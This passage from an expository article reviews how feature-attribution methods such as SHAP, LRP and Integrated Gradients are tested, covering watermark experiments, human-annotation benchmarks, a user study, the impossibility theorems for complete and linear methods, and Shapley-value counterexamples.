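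Clark and colleagues conclude that salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the image, influences the scores far more than anything the network has learned. In a second test, they inverted the brightness values, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, and retrained the networks. Accuracy stayed the same, but with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the score of its area instead of raising it. The baseline can explain part of this reversal. A bright watermark is far from a baseline of zero in the usual coding, where zero means black, but close to it in the inverted coding, where zero means white.

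Another experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, changed the lightness of whole images instead of adding a watermark. Every method except deconvolution assigned more credit to lightness in lighter images, whether or not lightness had indicated the class in training.

A developer looking for a spurious cue therefore couldn't use the map to tell whether her network depends on the watermark or has learned to cope with it, because the watermark would be highlighted in both cases. The result also weakens some of the tests with planted answers. A method that tends to highlight whatever stands out will highlight a visible watermark without having detected the network's reliance on it. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that SHAP gave large watermarks more credit than small ones.

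But the experiment doesn't establish that the scores were wrong about the networks. Networks trained without watermarks did worse on photographs that had them, so the watermark affected their output, and a faithful explanation would give it some credit. In the balanced networks, the watermark could also be a suppressor, which the network subtracts from the picture underneath. A more direct test would compare the watermark's score with how much each network's output changes when the watermark is added.

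The measure also drops the signs of the scores. The watermark should count towards "dog" for a confounded network but might count either way for a balanced one, and RIW doesn't reflect this difference. Keeping or dropping the signs had already made a large difference in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests. All five methods pass signals back through the network, and the researchers used only one type of network, with default settings. LIME and occlusion might do better, because they compare outputs with and without parts of the image.

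### Words that people have marked

Human annotations have a practical advantage over the other two standards because they are available for ordinary texts and photographs, where nobody knows the formula relating features to labels. Kamp and colleagues, for example, used them to compare attribution methods.

Atanasova and colleagues made them part of a broader comparison in 2020, in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained three types of network (a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer) on pairs of sentences, film reviews and tweets, for all of which people had marked the relevant words. They then compared gradient-based methods with occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling on five tests:

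- Human agreement: do the highest-scoring words match the marked ones?
- Confidence: can one predict from the scores how confident the model is?
- Faithfulness: does the model's performance drop when the highest-scoring words are masked?
- Consistency across models: do models with similar internal activity get similar explanations?
- Consistency across data: do similar texts get similar explanations?

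Gradient-based methods did best overall across the tasks and networks. The comparison is more informative than a single score, and it measures agreement with people separately from faithfulness. But an overall ranking combines the two, so a strong result on one can offset a weak result on the other. The faithfulness test also works by removing parts of the input, which can produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

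Agreement with people is the most doubtful sign of quality of the five, because it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. In the review "dull and overlong, 4 / 10", people would mark "dull" and "overlong". If the classifier relies on the rating, as Bastings and colleagues report that such classifiers often do, a faithful explanation ranks "4" and "10" highest and matches none of the marked words. A program that looks up emotional words in a dictionary would match both marked words without running the classifier.

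When methods are compared on the same model, the one closest to the marks should be the most faithful if the model mostly relies on the marked words. But people consult an explanation to find out which words the model relies on, so the experimenter would first have to establish this by other means, for example by changing the marked words and checking whether the prediction changes.

Clark and colleagues raise a related objection to tuning a method until it matches annotations. Suppose researchers tune a method to highlight the lesions that pathologists have marked on tissue images. They can then use its maps to confirm that a network uses lesions, but the maps are biased evidence of whether the network is fit for use. The maps may also miss a sign of disease that the network has learned but the pathologists don't know about.

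Human annotations are still a reasonable standard for the separate question of whether a model makes decisions for reasons people would accept. But the answer depends on the model as much as on the attribution method, so a poor match between attributions and annotations doesn't show whether the model or the method is responsible.

### Do more correct explanations help people?

Plausibility is also different from usefulness, which researchers can test by asking people to use an explanation instead of judging it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people understand a model better when its explanations are more correct. Earlier studies of image classifiers had found no clear link between correctness and understanding, but their participants could often recognise the objects themselves. Baer and colleagues chose a task where intuition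 wouldn't help.

They recruited 200 people with university degrees and showed them irregular curves. Each curve had 200 points and contained either a peak or a valley, 30 points long, at a random position among random ups and downs of similar size. A simulated AI labelled a curve "A" if it contained the peak and "B" if it contained the valley. A heat map showed which part of the curve the label was based on, but not whether that part was a peak or a valley, so participants had to look at the curve and work out the rule. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback.

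The researchers varied correctness by moving the highlighted area sideways until it overlapped the true one by a set amount. Each participant saw only one level of correctness.

| Overlap with the true area | Average accuracy | Named the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. People did significantly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 15 percentage points to a tiny improvement. Baer and colleagues suspect a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which an explanation is of little use for this task.

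Participants differed more than the averages show. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 predicted at least 80% of the labels, while many others stayed near 50%. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got above 75%. So less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, and even fully correct ones left many people guessing. Only 12 of the 23 who predicted well could name the rule.

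People were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group did hardly better than chance. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed. Such ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether an explanation has worked, although developers can collect them cheaply.

If the threshold holds elsewhere, a method that improves from 55% to 70% on a test of correctness may be no more useful, while an improvement from 70% to 100% could matter a great deal. But the percentages measure overlap with a single area on a curve, and nobody knows how they translate into deletion scores or errors in Shapley values. The study also had no group without explanations, so the poor results at 70% and 55% could mean either that the heat maps didn't help or that they directed people to the wrong place.

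The simulated AI always followed the true rule, so a correct explanation was right about both the model and the data. Baer and colleagues propose separating the two in a future study, using an AI that has learned a spurious pattern, like the snow behind the wolves. Participants would see an explanation that is right about the AI but wrong about the task, and the study could show whether they notice the AI's flawed reasoning.

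## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Experiments test attribution methods on particular models, but a theorem can cover every model of a certain kind. Sundararajan and colleagues used proofs to argue for methods with properties such as completeness and linearity. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with both properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing on some common questions about how a model behaves.

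### A rising and a falling model with the same score

Suppose two models each use a single feature, $x$. An applicant has $x = 1$, and the baseline is $x = 0$. Model A returns $x$. Model B's output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$, which is 1 for both models. But a small increase in $x$ would raise A's output and lower B's.

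Conversely, two models can behave identically near the applicant and have different scores. Model C falls from 6 at $x = 0$ to 0.8 at $x = 0.8$ and equals $x$ from then on. It behaves exactly like A near the applicant, but its score is −5.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Complete score | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| C | 6 | 1 | −5 | 1 |

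The gradient distinguishes A from B but not from C, which is right if the applicant wants to know what a small change would do. A complete score can't do this, because it also depends on the output at the baseline, which may be far from the applicant.

### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise the example by treating the user's question as a statistical test. She wants to know how the output changes as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value while the other features stay fixed. Her null hypothesis might be that the output rises over this range, and the alternative that it falls. She sees only the scores $\phi$ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(\phi)$.

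Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the models for which the null hypothesis is true and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those for which the alternative is true. Specificity is her lowest probability of being right about any model in $\mathcal{F}_0$, and sensitivity is the same for $\mathcal{F}_1$:

$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f))$$

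A perfect test scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both, and one who always rejects the null hypothesis scores 0 and 1. Both of these users get a total of 1. The theorem states that no test based on a complete and linear method can do better:

$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1$$

Models A and B show why. If the user rejects "rising" with probability $q$ whenever the score is 1, she is right about A with probability $1 - q$ and about B with probability $q$. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever rule she follows.

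Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues need to assume it only for models whose output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Each feature then gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. A and B could therefore be models with 100 features that ignore 99 of them.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously within some range around its actual value, and that the baseline includes values outside that range. It also assumes that, for any behaviour within the range, the class of possible models includes some that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks with ReLU units meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some model in the class has both. Without further knowledge of the model,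 the score therefore gives no information about the behaviour.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical questions. The first, which researchers call recourse, is whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome. The second is whether the model responds at all to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. This theorem concerns the neighbourhood the user asked about, whereas Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem guarantees a failure on some neighbourhood that may be far away.

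### How common are the failures?

A worst case could be very rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average. They took models of the form $f(x) = a x^n - x$, drew $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and explained the output at $x = 1$. For certain baselines, a complete method gives a score with the wrong sign for 25% to 50% of these models.

If $n = 2$ and the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the score is $0.4a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 2.5. The slope at 1 is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5. The signs therefore differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which is the case for about 30% of the models. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. With a single baseline value of 0.8, which is closer to the input, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models.

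They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables of data on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 20 test cases from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. They used these outputs to determine whether raising the feature leads to a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then checked how well the scores predicted both results.

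SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably. On image data, every method did about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for the gradient at an input to indicate how the network behaves a little further from that input.

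These experiments are evidence that the theorem is relevant beyond artificial models. However, the true answers came from small changes to one feature, which favours methods that examine the model near the input. The version of LIME they used also sampled only points close to the input. On images, the questions concerned single pixels, while the SHAP program hid whole groups of pixels. A method could fail this test and still show which object the network had used.

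### Querying the model directly

If the user's question is specific, she can answer it by running the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for the question of whether the output responds to a feature. Suppose the output either stays the same or changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$, and suppose it never changes faster than $L$ times the feature. After $n$ random queries, the specificity is 1 and

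$$\text{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

The limit $L$ matters because it stops the output from changing abruptly. If the output differs by $\varepsilon$ at any point, it must also differ over a stretch around that point, and a random query has a fair chance of landing in that stretch. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, the chance is 40%, so five random queries find the effect 92% of the time.

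The number of queries needed rises steeply if several features can change together. For ten features and otherwise similar numbers, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The user also needs to know $L$, which she usually won't for a large network. Testing a single suspected feature takes few queries, though, and Zhou and colleagues recommended a similar test for a suspected watermark.

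### What the theorem leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, is about methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. It shows that having both properties isn't enough to answer certain questions. Some later papers misreport this result. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so that disagreement is unavoidable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", but Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value satisfy both.

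Other questions can still be answered. Model B's score of 1 correctly gives the difference in its output between an applicant with $x = 1$ and someone with $x = 0$. It misleads the applicant only if she takes it as advice about what to change. A closer baseline can also make the score more useful for advice. With a baseline of 0.9, A scores 0.1 and B scores −0.2, so both signs are right.

The theorem also fails for model classes that are simple enough. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study methods that are complete and linear and give unused features a score of 0. They prove that any such method returns

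$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} + \text{remainder}$$

If small changes to the model cause only small changes in the scores, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder, which is zero for a linear model. In the one-feature case, a score of 1 over a distance of 1 means the average slope is 1. If the slope changes by less than 2 for each unit of $x$, it can't have fallen to 0 by $x = 1$, so the output must still be rising there. Model B breaks this condition because its slope jumps from 2 to −2.

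Taimeskhanov and Garreau regard completeness as too restrictive and keep only linearity. They define scores for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build other models from these. In one version with two features, the first feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other ranges over all its values. Dropping completeness takes this score outside the theorem but doesn't solve the problem, because if a model ignores the other feature, the score is the model's output, which is 1 for both A and B.

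Gradients have a similar weakness. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models the bank might be using that would give this applicant her actual output. They call an explanation informative if the models it doesn't rule out form a less complex set, measured by how well they can fit random labels. For linear models, the output and the gradient together leave only one candidate. For differentiable functions in general, the gradient is uninformative, because a function's slope at one point can be changed while the function stays almost the same everywhere else.

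For example, the function

$$f(x) = x - 0.001 \sin\big(5000(x - 1)\big)$$

never differs from model A by more than 0.001, but its gradient at $x = 1$ is −4. An applicant who relied on the gradient would be wrong about any change large enough to matter. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 would give about 1, which has the right sign. The advantage of gradients in Bilodeau and colleagues' theory therefore applies only to changes that are small enough for the model in question.

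Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is uninformative over all decision trees but informative over shallow ones. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are limited. A developer could therefore publish such a limit with the explanation, or guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant. Günther and colleagues call current explanations meaningless for auditing because they lack such guarantees. This objection is sound for an auditor, who usually wants to know how the model treats other people too. It is too strong for someone who asks only about one input, since an "uninformative" gradient is still the correct slope at that point.

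### When the only relevant feature scores zero

Another line of criticism uses logic and very small models. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, which could be a guarantor and a house. The table shows the model's output for each combination.

| | House | No house |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| No guarantor | 1.5 | −0.5 |

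An applicant has both a guarantor and a house, so her output is 1. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Revealing the guarantor first raises the expected output by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1. Revealing it second lowers the expected output by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. The guarantor's Shapley value is therefore 0. Revealing the house adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so the house's Shapley value is 0.25.

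Létoffé and colleagues consider these scores misleading, because the guarantor alone guarantees the output. Their standard is a set of features $S$ that is sufficient for the prediction:

$$\text{for every input } z: \quad z_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x)$$

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. The only abductive explanation here is the guarantor, so the house is irrelevant. In their other example, with three features, the only relevant feature scores 0 and the two irrelevant ones score 0.08 and −0.5. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already raised this possibility, along with others such as an irrelevant feature ranking above a relevant one.

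The guarantor's value is zero because its two effects cancel out. Neither sampling error nor the choice between marginal and conditional values can explain the zero, because the calculations are exact and the features in these examples are independent. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a clinical study by Liu and colleagues for concluding that eligibility rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on patients' survival. A rule that researchers either apply or drop doesn't vary continuously, so the theorem doesn't directly cover this case, but the guarantor example shows how such an inference can go wrong.

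The examples refute SHAP only if its scores should measure relevance in this sense. The house is irrelevant to this applicant's output, but it changes the output by 2 points for anyone without a guarantor. SHAP includes such people because it compares her with the average applicant. Someone who wants that comparison has no reason to demand a score of 0 for the house.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) defends the definition of relevance by pointing out that researchers in logic have used it since the 1990s, and that it fits the results of searches for adversarial examples (altered inputs that change the prediction). It answers the objection that the example models are too small by citing the vast number of counterexamples. But counterexamples from small models don't show how often the problem occurs in models that people use. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge a continuing controversy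 over how their explanations relate to the older logical definition.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) says that the NeurIPS conference did not accept it and recommends reading the public reviews. The rejection doesn't affect the paper's examples, which anyone can check by hand.

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the expected output $v(S)$ with a function based on sufficient sets. For example, if $v(S)$ is 1 when the features in $S$ guarantee the output and 0 otherwise, the guarantor scores 1 and the house scores 0. The dispute is therefore about what to divide among the features. Shapley's theorem leaves that choice open, as Sundararajan and Najmi had stressed.

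### Zero scores across many inputs

A score of 0 for one applicant doesn't mean that the model never uses the feature. If she had a guarantor but no house, the guarantor would score 0.5. Even a feature that scores 0 for every applicant in the data can affect the model's output. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model whose output depends on a feature with a marginal SHAP score of 0 at every point in the data. This is possible because marginal SHAP also runs the model on unrealistic combinations of features. In the score, the outputs on those combinations can cancel the feature's effect on real data.

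They also prove a positive result for the case where each feature can take any of its values in the data independently of the others. In that case, a feature's marginal SHAP score is 0 for every resulting combination if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on that feature for any of them. In practice, a developer can shuffle each column of the data separately, compute SHAP scores for the shuffled rows and average their absolute values for each feature. If a feature's average is small, removing it changes the output little. The guarantee holds for Kernel SHAP even if it approximates the Shapley values badly.

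This doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem concerns the explanation of one input. Many scores together can establish something about the whole model that a single score can't, but the applicant can't learn from it whether to raise or lower a feature.

### Rankings of correlated features

In a May 2026 preprint, Caraker and two colleagues, all independent researchers, claim that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Stable" means that the ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that scores add up. Features are ranked by their importance to the model overall, for example by average absolute SHAP score, and not by their contribution to one prediction.

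The main assumption is that retraining can produce models that rank any two correlated features in opposite orders. Suppose one version of a bank's model relies more on income and another more on the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the model that relies more on the debt-to-income ratio, so it isn't faithful to that model. This is the full proof, which Caraker and colleagues describe as deliberately simple.

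The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must if the two features play interchangeable roles and training is random, although they concede that one step of this argument is informal. Two correlated features needn't be interchangeable. If one is consistently more useful, every version of the model may rank it first. Training may also involve no randomness, as was probably true of the XGBoost models in Thackshanaramana's 24-dataset study. Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but that check can't establish that the assumption holds for a bank's models.

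They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, so the problem also occurs in practice. They propose training perhaps 25 models, averaging the scores and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. This suits someone who wants to know which features are useful for predicting default, but not an applicant who wants an explanation of the particular model that turned her down.
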